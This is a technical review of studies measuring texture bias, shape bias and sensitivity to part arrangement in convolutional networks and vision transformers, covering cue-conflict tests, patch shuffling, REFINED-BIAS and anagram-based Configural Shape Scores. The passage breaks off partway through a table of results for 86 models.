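Adding a painting's style to a photograph is artificial. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They first checked whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so difficulty with large shapes can't explain the texture bias.

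One cause of texture bias was the way engineers crop training photographs. Standard training uses random crops that cover anywhere from 8% to 100% of the image, enlarged to full size. A crop of a bicycle may contain tyre tread and a few spokes but no complete wheel, so texture predicts the label more reliably than shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on central crops only, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. AlexNet, VGG-16 and a version of Inception showed similar or smaller increases.

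Changing the appearance of the training photographs had an even larger effect. Distorting their colours, blurring them and adding noise all make fine surface detail less reliable. Hermann and colleagues combined these changes step by step and reported both the shape bias and how often ResNet-50 chose each cue.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Images classified by shape | Images classified by texture | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
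|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of images classified by shape more than tripled, so the network became better at using shape in these images. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, so texture seems to be useful evidence for this architecture and test set.

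The table also shows that the standard network chose neither cue for about 40% of the images, and these images are not counted in its shape bias.

A network can have a higher shape bias mainly because it is worse at recognising texture. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to work out how far an image had been rotated, then trained only a new final classifier on the ImageNet labels. This network's shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels throughout. Yet it classified only 14.2% of images by shape, against 13.5% for the other network. Almost all of the difference in shape bias came from texture, by which it classified 29.8% of images, against 48.2% for the other network.

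The training task affected shape bias less than the training images did. SimCLR, which teaches a network without labels to represent altered versions of the same photograph similarly, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention made little difference (20.2% compared with 23.2%).

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether texture-biased networks lose shape information before the output. They trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from the networks' hidden layers. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Using ResNet-50's last layer before pooling, the classifiers identified texture for 80.9% of the images and shape for 66.2%. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they identified shape more often than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%. A researcher could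 therefore find good evidence of an object's shape inside a network whose labels usually don't depend on shape.

### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, argues that the cue-conflict test is unfair to both networks and people.

One objection is that an image with the "texture" of a chair may also contain the chair's colours and recognisable pieces of its contour. Geirhos and colleagues count a region as texture if its statistics are the same throughout, and they say explicitly that it may contain local shapes, as in the picture of many bottles. A network that labels such an image "bottle" may have recognised a small bottle by its shape.

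Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last grid contain pieces of a cat's outline and all 49 contain elephant skin. If each piece of outline adds 2 to the evidence for "cat" and each piece of skin adds 1 to the evidence for "elephant", the totals are 40 and 49. The network classifies the image as "elephant" even though a piece of outline counts twice as much as a piece of skin. This objection is serious for networks that average evidence over positions, but it doesn't make a high shape bias impossible, since the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached a shape bias of 81% on the same images.

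The last objection is that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could explain some of the gap between people and networks, but not why the networks chose texture.

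### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting two cues in competition. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the patches, and to suppress local shape they did the same with a 6×6 grid. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

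Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in the 16 categories that Geirhos and colleagues had used. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images to text.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
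| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 did almost as well on images stripped of most of their fine texture as on images with their global layout scrambled, but its performance collapsed when the images were shuffled in smaller pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. The ViT depended on local shape at least as much as the modern ResNet-50 did, so architecture mattered less on this test than one might expect.

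The 6×6 shuffle clearly did more damage than the filter. This shows that local shape matters more than texture only if the two treatments were equally strong, and Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that they were not. On a scale where the original image scores 1, the filter left 0.52 of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape.

The scores are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The texture score measures how much the brightness varies within small windows and how much fine detail the image contains. The shape score compares edges at the same positions in the original and altered images. If someone swapped the left and right halves of a photograph, nearly every small contour would stay intact, but the shape score would drop because the contours had moved. A shape score of 0.18 therefore shows that the layout of the edges is gone, but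 not how many local shapes are gone.

A result from aerial photographs partly answers the objection that the filter was too weak. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five sets of aerial images, with classes such as farmland and beach. The same kind of filter substantially reduced accuracy on these images, while shuffling had less effect than it did on everyday photographs. So the filter can reveal a strong dependence on texture. The comparison is not exact, because the important patterns in aerial photographs may be finer and easier to smooth away.

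### What the finer grid destroys

The patch size is a more serious problem for the conclusion. In a 224-pixel image, the patches of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. Shuffling them breaks up any feature that crosses a patch boundary, whether it is a curve or a stretch of tread.

BagNet-33 classifies images using only squares 33 pixels wide. About 44% of the squares of this size in an image lie entirely within one patch of a 3×3 grid, but only about 3% lie within one patch of a 6×6 grid. A network that added up evidence from such squares would lose some of it when the 3×3 grid was shuffled and almost all of it when the 6×6 grid was shuffled. The basic ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, which would occur whether the squares contained texture or local shape.

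The result does count against a network that uses only very fine texture. The 6×6 shuffle leaves about two-thirds of all 9-pixel-wide squares intact, so such a network should keep much more than 28% of its accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 therefore needs unbroken regions larger than a few pixels, but these could contain contours, a coarse texture or both.

Shuffling also adds straight edges where unrelated patches meet. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges by copying them, as lines two pixels wide, onto unshuffled photographs.

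| Network | 4×4 grid, lines only | 4×4 grid, shuffled | 8×8 grid, lines only | 8×8 grid, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

The grid lines alone hardly affected ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network. For the basic ResNet-50, the lines of the 8×8 grid removed almost half of the accuracy, and shuffling removed most of the rest. Burgert and colleagues are right that the artificial edges don't explain the whole effect, but the edges explain a large part of it for the ResNets and nearly all of it for the modern ResNet-50 on the 4×4 grid. Some of the accuracy lost to the lines may be due to a loss of shape, because the lines interrupt real contours.

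The modern network's training may also have prepared it for this test. It included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, so the network had often seen straight seams between unrelated content. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between their treatments and training methods could have affected the results. The rise from 28% to 62% may therefore overstate how well the modern network has learned to classify images without local shape.

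### The choice of photographs

Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. These photographs probably contain more evidence than the network needs, so it can lose much of that evidence before its answer changes. Any treatment could therefore seem to have a weaker effect than it would on average photographs.

The results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes suggest that it did. A ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy on them after texture suppression, compared with 80% on the selected photographs. Part of the difference must come from the harder task, since telling dog breeds apart requires finer distinctions than telling a dog from a car. With the 6×6 shuffle, the network kept 24%. Texture therefore matters more than the main experiment suggests, but suppressing it still reduced accuracy less than shuffling did, both on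 average and in 88% of the classes.

Most of the exceptions are unsurprising. Images of zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls tolerated shuffling unusually well. Images of alligators, bath towels and Chesapeake Bay retrievers were unusually sensitive to the texture filter. Farahat and colleagues had also found that zebras tolerate scrambling, using a quite different method.

The scoring rule affected the comparison with people. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave that category a probability above 0.5, whereas people could pick the name they thought most likely. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's top answer regardless of its probability, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle instead of 28%, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% instead of 65%. ConvNeXtV2 then did about as well as people.

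### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Their main objection to the shape bias is that a ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right for 8% of images and the texture right for 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that gets them right for 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises each cue ten times as often.

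Participants also had to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture only 42% of the time. This is a new reason to doubt the comparison with people, because part of the human shape bias of 95.9% may have arisen from people often being unable to recognise the texture. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in style transfer balance two mathematical terms, but they don't make the cues equally recognisable.

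Restricting the answers to 16 categories also hides errors. For a cat-shaped image, a network might rank "rabbit" first and "cat" second. If "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat" as a success for shape. Kim and colleagues found that when convolutional networks could use all of their classes, they identified the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so they recognised neither in most images.

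Their replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, uses separate images for shape and texture. The shape images come from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses and clocks. An algorithm isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws its contours in white on black. The texture images come from ten other categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and consist of rearranged crops from inside the object. Each category has 300 images.

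The score depends on how highly a network ranks the correct class among all its classes. If the correct class has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, the sensitivity over $N$ images is

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If a model ranks the correct class first, second and hundredth on three images, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. REFINED-BIAS reports sensitivity separately for shape and texture. It also calculates a texture preference, which is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

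Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. (The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, would make it 0.50.) They present the 0.49 result as agreeing with Burgert and colleagues that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture.

The separate scores are more informative than the preference. The table compares ResNet-50s trained in different ways, including adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network.

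| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe (A1) | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet with Stylized-ImageNet, then ImageNet alone | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, with the largest changes of one type | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training greatly increases a network's shape bias, while the modern recipe barely changes it. But the sensitivities suggest that the adversarially trained network is worse than the standard one at recognising contours, and that the network with modern training is much better at recognising contours and also better at recognising texture. This is good evidence that researchers should not use the shape bias alone to judge whether a network has learned to use shape.

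REFINED-BIAS is weaker evidence about what a standard ResNet-50 does with an ordinary photograph. It tests shape on hourglasses and texture on strawberries, so the two cues belong to different kinds of object and never compete. The preference of 0.49 means that the network recognises distinctive contours about as well as distinctive surfaces. With ten harder shapes, the number would have been higher. This result can't contradict a finding about which cue determines the classification when both are present.

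The results depend on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues included categories without a distinctive shape or surface, training methods that should increase shape preference no longer had a significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories. But many of the objects a classifier has to recognise lack a distinctive shape or surface, so conclusions drawn from distinctive categories may not apply to them.

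Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for relying on ratios. The first criticism is consistent with measurements showing that the filter left about half of the texture in place. The second is less convincing, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate figure for each cue and divide it only by the network's own accuracy on the original photographs. Kim and colleagues also show that ResNet-50s trained to use shape appear to have shifted towards texture on the suppression test. They treat this as a failure of the test, but that assumes the training had its intended effect, which is one of the things a test should establish.

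The tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. A network might recognise a bicycle from either tyre tread or the curve of a rim. It would keep its accuracy when one cue was missing and score well on each cue alone. When the cues conflicted, its answer would follow whichever gave the stronger signal. The network would therefore appear to rely on neither cue in a suppression test, to use both in REFINED-BIAS, and to prefer one in a cue-conflict test. The modern ResNet-50 behaves somewhat like this. It lost little accuracy when the filter weakened texture, and it was more sensitive to both cues than the standard network.

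### Where texture ends and local shape begins

The disagreement is partly about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture. Kim and colleagues would probably agree, since they define texture as a pattern that repeats and shape as structure that doesn't. Burgert and colleagues regard the contours in such a picture as local shape that has leaked into the texture cue. A network that responds to the neck of a bottle could therefore be texture-biased under one definition and reliant on local shape under another.

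The findings about scale don't depend on these definitions. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with patches about 75 pixels wide and 28% with patches about 37 pixels wide, although the artificial edges account for some of the loss with the smaller patches. So most of the evidence it needs for these photographs must fit within regions about 75 pixels wide. This agrees well with Farahat and colleagues, who found that receptive fields larger than 47 pixels brought limited further improvement.

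The BagNets' scores on REFINED-BIAS give some indication of what these regions contain. On the contour images, shape sensitivity was 0.05 for BagNet-9, 0.10 for BagNet-17 and 0.24 for BagNet-33, so larger patches capture more useful contour. ResNet-50 scored 0.56, apparently because it can use contours that extend beyond 33 pixels when an image contains nothing else, although BagNets may also perform worse on white lines on black. On texture, BagNet-33 scored higher than ResNet-50 (0.80 against 0.57), so an ordinary ResNet-50 differs from a BagNet in more than the size of the region it can use.

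If a bicycle fills a 224-pixel photograph, a region 75 pixels wide might contain most of a wheel, or a piece of rim with several spokes. A ResNet-50 with basic training probably uses features of about this size, plausibly including contours, but the evidence does not show that it needs the complete circle of the wheel. Attributing the classification to a single cue is even riskier for networks with modern training, because they can often classify the photograph correctly when either texture or local shape is badly damaged.

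## Whether rearranging an object changes the classification

A ResNet-50 may need regions large enough to hold most of a wheel and still give the same label wherever the wheels are. Experimenters can test this by rearranging the pieces of an object and checking how the network's output changes. Burgert and colleagues shuffled photographs mainly to learn how large the pieces have to be. Other researchers have tested the effect of arrangement, first on convolutional networks and then on vision transformers.

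### Labels, confidence and internal representations

Rearranging an object can change a network's label, lower its confidence in the same label, or change only its internal representation of the image. Suppose the logit for "bicycle" is 10 and the next highest logit is 4. If detaching the wheels from the frame lowers the first logit to 6, the label stays the same, but the probability of "bicycle", counting only these two classes, falls from 99.8% to 88%, which a study that recorded only labels would miss.

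Rearranging an object can also change a network's features without affecting its decision. If the final layer is linear and the rearrangement changes the features it receives by $\Delta$, the logit for class $c$, with weights $w_c$, changes by $w_c\cdot\Delta$. This is zero whenever $\Delta$ is at right angles to $w_c$, however large $\Delta$ is. A changed representation alone is therefore little evidence that the rearrangement affected the decision. A changed label is good evidence that it did, while an unchanged label is only weak evidence that it did not.

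### Silhouettes with their parts rearranged

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet (2012) and VGG-19 (2014) in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They first checked whether these networks could recognise objects without their usual texture, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five most probable.

| Images | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
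|---|---|---|
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Photographs of glass figurines | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The silhouette scores are broadly in line with those of Kubilius and colleagues. The other scores are very low, but much of this could be because the images were unfamiliar to the network. VGG-19 put "envelope" among its top five answers for 19 of the 40 outline drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. Changing a silhouette's colour does not change its shape, yet VGG-19 recognised only 7 of the 40 silhouettes in white on black and 9 in red on white, and one of its top answers for a red cannon was "fire engine".

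Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They rearranged the parts of each to destroy the overall outline but keep most of the local curves. VGG-19's top five guesses still included the right class for every object except the shirt, for which they included "sweatshirt" instead. Ten people who saw each image for one second could name only 28% of the rearranged objects, compared with 97% of a set of intact silhouettes. With unlimited time, they could still name only 37% of the rearranged objects.

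A second change had the opposite effect. Baker and colleagues kept the overall outline of the same six objects but gave it a sawtooth edge. A new group of people named 92% of these objects after one second. VGG-19 never ranked the correct class in its top five, and ranked it 96th on average. Its answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers.

Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks have access to local shape but none to global shape. The experiments support the claim about local shape better than the claim about global shape. VGG-19 mostly kept the same labels when the silhouettes were rearranged, but its probability for the correct class was on average 2.26 times as high for the intact ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may have come from local features that the cuts destroyed. The sawtooth edge not only removed local evidence for a camel but also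 added local evidence for curly fur, which could have outweighed any use the network made of the outline. The sample of six silhouettes was also very small.

The comparison with people is also uneven. VGG-19 has to divide its probability among 1,000 classes, none of which is "pieces of a violin". People could say what was wrong with the figures, and one described the violin as pieces of a broken guitar. A network that detected the disorder could show it only by giving lower probabilities or a wrong label. The anagrams of Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem because both arrangements of the pieces show an object that has a name.

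### Animals with one half reversed

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) used a milder rearrangement. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves to make what they called "Frankensteins". These confused people but not the convolutional networks, according to EEDesignIt's summary of the study, *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. The study's dataset, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022), also includes fragmented silhouettes.

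Unlike a violin with its parts scattered, a Frankenstein is still a single figure, so people's difficulty with it can't come from seeing a heap of fragments. It also tests configuration more directly, since the head and legs are both present and only their relation is wrong.

But each half stays intact. The upper half of a dog seen from the side may contain the head, back and tail in their normal order, and a network could depend on that order and still classify the Frankenstein correctly. The result is therefore evidence that the two halves do not need to match, but it does not show whether the arrangement within a half matters.

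Flipping half of a symmetrical shape hardly changes it. A frog seen from above keeps almost the same outline, so the flip should not make it harder for people or networks to recognise. The more such shapes a test contains, the smaller the average effect it can detect. Silhouettes also differ greatly from the photographs used to train the networks. A network might depend on layout in photographs but rely on a few familiar curves in silhouettes.

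### Networks trained on stylised images

The high shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet could reflect local or global shape. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two by making two texturised versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs. They scrambled the layout with the Gram-matrix method that Brendel and Bethge had used.

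The task is to pick the odd one out of the three images. For people, the right answer is the original photograph. For a network, Wen and colleagues took the feature vector $F_i$ that its final layer produces for each image and computed the average distance to the other two:

$$D_i=\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}\left(1-\frac{F_i\cdot F_j}{\lVert F_i\rVert\,\lVert F_j\rVert}\right)$$

The image with the largest $D_i$ counts as the network's choice. The 32 people in the experiment saw each set of three images for 800 milliseconds and were right 85.5% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

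A standard ResNet-50 scored 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images scored 52.6%, despite its much higher shape bias. Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on both ordinary photographs and stylised ones, and it scored 73.3%. So training on stylised images doesn't necessarily harm performance on this test, but it does little to improve it. By contrast, the second network's accuracy on stylised photographs was twice that of the standard one (52.2% against 26.1%).

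Wen and colleagues suggest that stylised training teaches a network to rely on local features that survive a change of style. In their examples, the pixels that most influenced the network's response to an owl were around its eye. A few examples aren't enough to establish this, but the idea is consistent with BagNet-33 correctly classifying almost half of the stylised images.

Let $O$ be the original, $A$ and $B$ the texturised versions, and $d$ the distance between two images. $D_O$ is larger than $D_A$ only if $d(O,B)$ is larger than $d(A,B)$, and larger than $D_B$ only if $d(O,A)$ is larger than $d(A,B)$. So a network succeeds only if it represents $A$ and $B$ as closer to each other than either is to $O$. A network that ignored layout completely should do little better than chance, so the standard ResNet-50's 69.4% suggests that its features change when the layout does. Low scores are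 harder to interpret, because a network that was very sensitive to layout might also fail, since $A$ and $B$ have different layouts too.

A high score also has more than one possible explanation. Texture synthesis may leave traces that $A$ and $B$ share, and a network could identify the photograph because it lacks them. Wen and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with 1,000 extra classes for texturised images, and it scored 98.6%. They take this to mean that it had learned to use global structure, and its sensitivity maps did cover more of the object, but it could also have solved the task by learning to detect the traces. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 77.7%, close to the 78.1% of the network trained with stylised images, so whatever it learned made little difference to ordinary classification.

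### Furniture in a room

In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) studied how AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, which date from 2012 to 2017, represent scenes internally. They made computer-generated images of rooms with four pieces of furniture. Each set of images showed two groups of furniture in the same two layouts. The second group had the same categories of furniture as the first but different items, such as a different lamp and a different chair. The researchers could then compare how much a layer's responses changed when the furniture moved and when it was replaced.

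In all four networks, early layers were more sensitive to layout and later layers to the identity of the furniture. This was true whether the networks had learned to classify scenes or objects, and whether or not the images showed the walls and floor.

The early sensitivity to layout is probably not configural processing in the usual sense, because units in early layers respond to small regions at fixed positions. Moving a lamp changes which units respond, even if no unit relates the lamp to the chair. However, Tang and colleagues found that moving all the furniture together to the left or right had a different effect from rearranging it, so the measure picks up more than a change of position.

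In the later layers, which are closest to the decision, the result fits the view that networks represent what is present more than where it is. But the result concerns relative sensitivity, so some information about layout may remain. Networks may treat the layout of a room differently from the layout of an object's parts, because moving the bed doesn't change whether a room is a bedroom, while
putting a bicycle's wheels on top of its saddle makes it much less recognizable as a bicycle.

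### Why self-attention does not guarantee sensitivity to arrangement

Self-attention by itself does not depend on the order of the patches, as *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) points out, since a weighted sum is the same in any order. Without position codes, shuffling the patches would leave a vision transformer's class token, and so every logit, unchanged. Self-attention connects distant patches directly, which might help vision transformers relate distant parts better than convolutional networks do, but they need position codes to use the arrangement of those parts.

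All sensitivity to arrangement thus depends on how the network uses the position codes. Let $e_i$ be the vector for the content of patch $i$ and $p_i$ its position code. In the first layer, leaving aside scaling and normalisation, the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ is

$$(e_i+p_i)^{\top}M(e_j+p_j)=e_i^{\top}Me_j+e_i^{\top}Mp_j+p_i^{\top}Me_j+p_i^{\top}Mp_j$$

where $M$ combines the weights for queries and keys. The first term depends only on what the patches contain, and the other three involve position. Training determines $M$. If a piece of wheel, a piece of frame and a piece of chain are enough for the label "bicycle", training can make the content term dominate. The architecture allows a network to learn that the wheels should be below the saddle, but the network has to gain something from learning it.

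### Shuffled patches in early vision transformers

The first experiments suggested that the gain was small. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut ImageNet photographs into grids, shuffled the pieces and tested DeiT, a 2020 family of vision transformers trained with ImageNet labels. These models lost less accuracy than convolutional networks did. A transformer without position codes still classified ordinary photographs reasonably well, and shuffling affected it less than it did the version with codes.

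Naseer and colleagues also found that DeiT-S had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. A network can therefore classify by shape rather than texture more often than another and still tolerate shuffling better. This is another reason not to treat shape bias as a measure of sensitivity to configuration.

*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a ViT-B/16 trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k and then on the usual 1,000 classes. The network classified 84.1% of the intact photographs correctly. When the images, which were 384 pixels wide, were cut into pieces 32 pixels wide and shuffled, its accuracy fell to 57.8%. With pieces 24 pixels wide, its accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a comparable convolutional network. In some examples,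 ViT-B/16 gave the original label with high confidence even though people could not recognise the shuffled image.

Keeping more than half of the labels is remarkable when each piece is a twelfth of the image's width. But the 26-point loss means that shuffling changed many labels. The loss doesn't show how many of those labels depended on the arrangement of parts, because pieces this small also cut up the parts themselves. A bicycle wheel that fills a third of the image would be cut into more than a dozen pieces.

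The boundaries between the pieces also affect the comparison of architectures. ViT-B/16 divides the image into patches 16 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel piece contains four whole patches and no patch straddles a boundary. With 24-pixel pieces, many patches contain parts of two unrelated pieces. This probably explains some of the drop from 57.8% to 32.9%, although the smaller pieces also break up more features. Naseer and colleagues similarly found that accuracy peaked when the shuffled pieces coincided with the network's own patches. Convolutional kernels cross the boundaries wherever the boundaries fall. Part of the transformers' advantage on shuffled images may therefore come from how they divide the image, rather than from depending less on arrangement.

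### What training rewards

Qin and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 only on shuffled photographs and tested it on intact ones. It reached 79.1%, 5 points below the normally trained network, so learning the large-scale arrangement improves accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by at most a few points. The gap was 17 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions such as cartoons. Arrangement seems to matter more when the familiar surfaces are missing, as Farahat and colleagues had found with sketches.

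Changing the training objective can make a transformer sensitive to shuffled image patches. Qin and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the network towards equal probabilities for all classes whenever the patches were out of place. Accuracy on images with rearranged or rotated patches then fell almost to chance, while accuracy on intact photographs stayed the same or rose slightly. The architecture can therefore distinguish an intact object from a shuffled one, but a network could avoid the penalty by detecting the artificial boundaries between patches, without learning where an object's parts belong.

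Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, added a term to the training objective that pushes each patch of an object to draw information from other patches of that object and not from the background. On photographs with 20 classes of object, shuffling hardly reduced the performance of a standard ViT but greatly reduced that of the ViT trained with the extra term. Trivedy and colleagues infer that their network had learned more about the overall shape of objects. Another possibility is that the standard ViT was using background, such as grass or road surface, which is still recognisable after shuffling, and that the other ViT did worse because it had learned to ignore the background.

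To look for position information inside transformers, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict where in the image a patch had been, using only its token from a given layer. In a ViT trained on labels, the patch's position became much harder to predict in the deeper layers. It stayed easy to predict in a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer that learns without labels by filling in missing patches. The difference makes sense, because filling in a missing patch requires information about where it belongs.

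The table gives the same networks' scores on the odd-one-out test next to their shape bias, which Wen and colleagues could measure only for the networks that assign labels. DINO is another method of training without labels.

| Network | Shape bias | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| ViT-S | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B, trained with DINO | – | 74.9% |
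| ViT-B, trained as an MAE | – | 93.7% |

The transformers trained on labels had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 but did no better at picking out the intact photograph. The three versions of ViT-B have the same architecture, so the 39-point gap between the first and the last must come from training.

The MAE's score shows what information its features contain, not how it would classify a rearranged bicycle. A network trained to reconstruct pixels may retain many kinds of detail, including traces of texture synthesis. The loss of position information in the label-trained ViT could have two explanations. The network may have discarded the arrangement because it didn't help with classification, or an earlier layer may have used the positions to detect a wheel below a saddle, after which the individual tokens no longer had to encode them.

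## Which vision transformers recognise whole configurations, and how

The anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, in which both arrangements of the pieces have a correct label, allow a direct comparison of many pretrained models. Further experiments examine how some of these models recognise the arrangement.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly removing whatever it predicts to be noise, guided by a text prompt. To make an anagram, Doshi and colleagues applied such a model to two arrangements of the same canvas at once. Let $z$ be the noisy canvas, $\Pi$ the operation that moves its 16 squares into another order, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction of the noise. At each step, the method combines two predictions:

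$$\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z,\text{wolf})+\Pi^{-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(\Pi z,\text{elephant})$$

The first term makes the canvas look more like a wolf. The second makes the rearranged canvas look more like an elephant, and $\Pi^{-1}$ moves each square's correction back to where that square lies on the original canvas. The prompts specified simple black paint on a grey background, so the animals' surfaces provide little information about which animal is shown.

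The nine categories are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. If $x^{(1)}_i$ and $x^{(2)}_i$ are the two images of pair $i$, with correct labels $y^{(1)}_i$ and $y^{(2)}_i$, the Configural Shape Score of a classifier $f$ over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{CSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(1)}_i)=y^{(1)}_i\ \text{and}\ f(x^{(2)}_i)=y^{(2)}_i\big]$$

Guessing gets both images right in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the pairs, or 1.2%. A classifier that ignored arrangement would score zero, because it would give both images the same label and so never get both right.

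The network does not receive exactly the same content from the two images. Each image is 256 pixels wide, but the network receives only the central 224. If this is a plain crop, squares along the border lose a strip 16 pixels wide, and different squares lie there in each arrangement. New features can also form where squares meet.

Rearranging the squares also moves the dark paint. *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects* describes a similar problem with anagrams that turn into another object when rotated. The features stay the same, but properties such as the centre of mass usually change. A network might therefore tell some anagrams apart by whether the animal is tall or wide. This would be sensitivity to arrangement, but much cruder than relating a trunk to a head.

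### Scores of 86 models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained models. The published scores are multiples of 1/72 because the test has 72 pairs, matching the number of ordered pairs of different animals (9 × 8). The table converts the scores back into counts and adds 95% Wilson intervals.

| Model | Training | Pairs recognised | CSS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images to text | 56 of 72 | 77.8% | 67–86% |
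| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 of 72 | 61.1% | 50–72% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 of 72 | 23.6% | 15–35% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 of 72 | 16.7% | 10–27% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 4 of 72 | 5.6% | 2–13% |
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2 of 72 | 2.8% | 1–10% |
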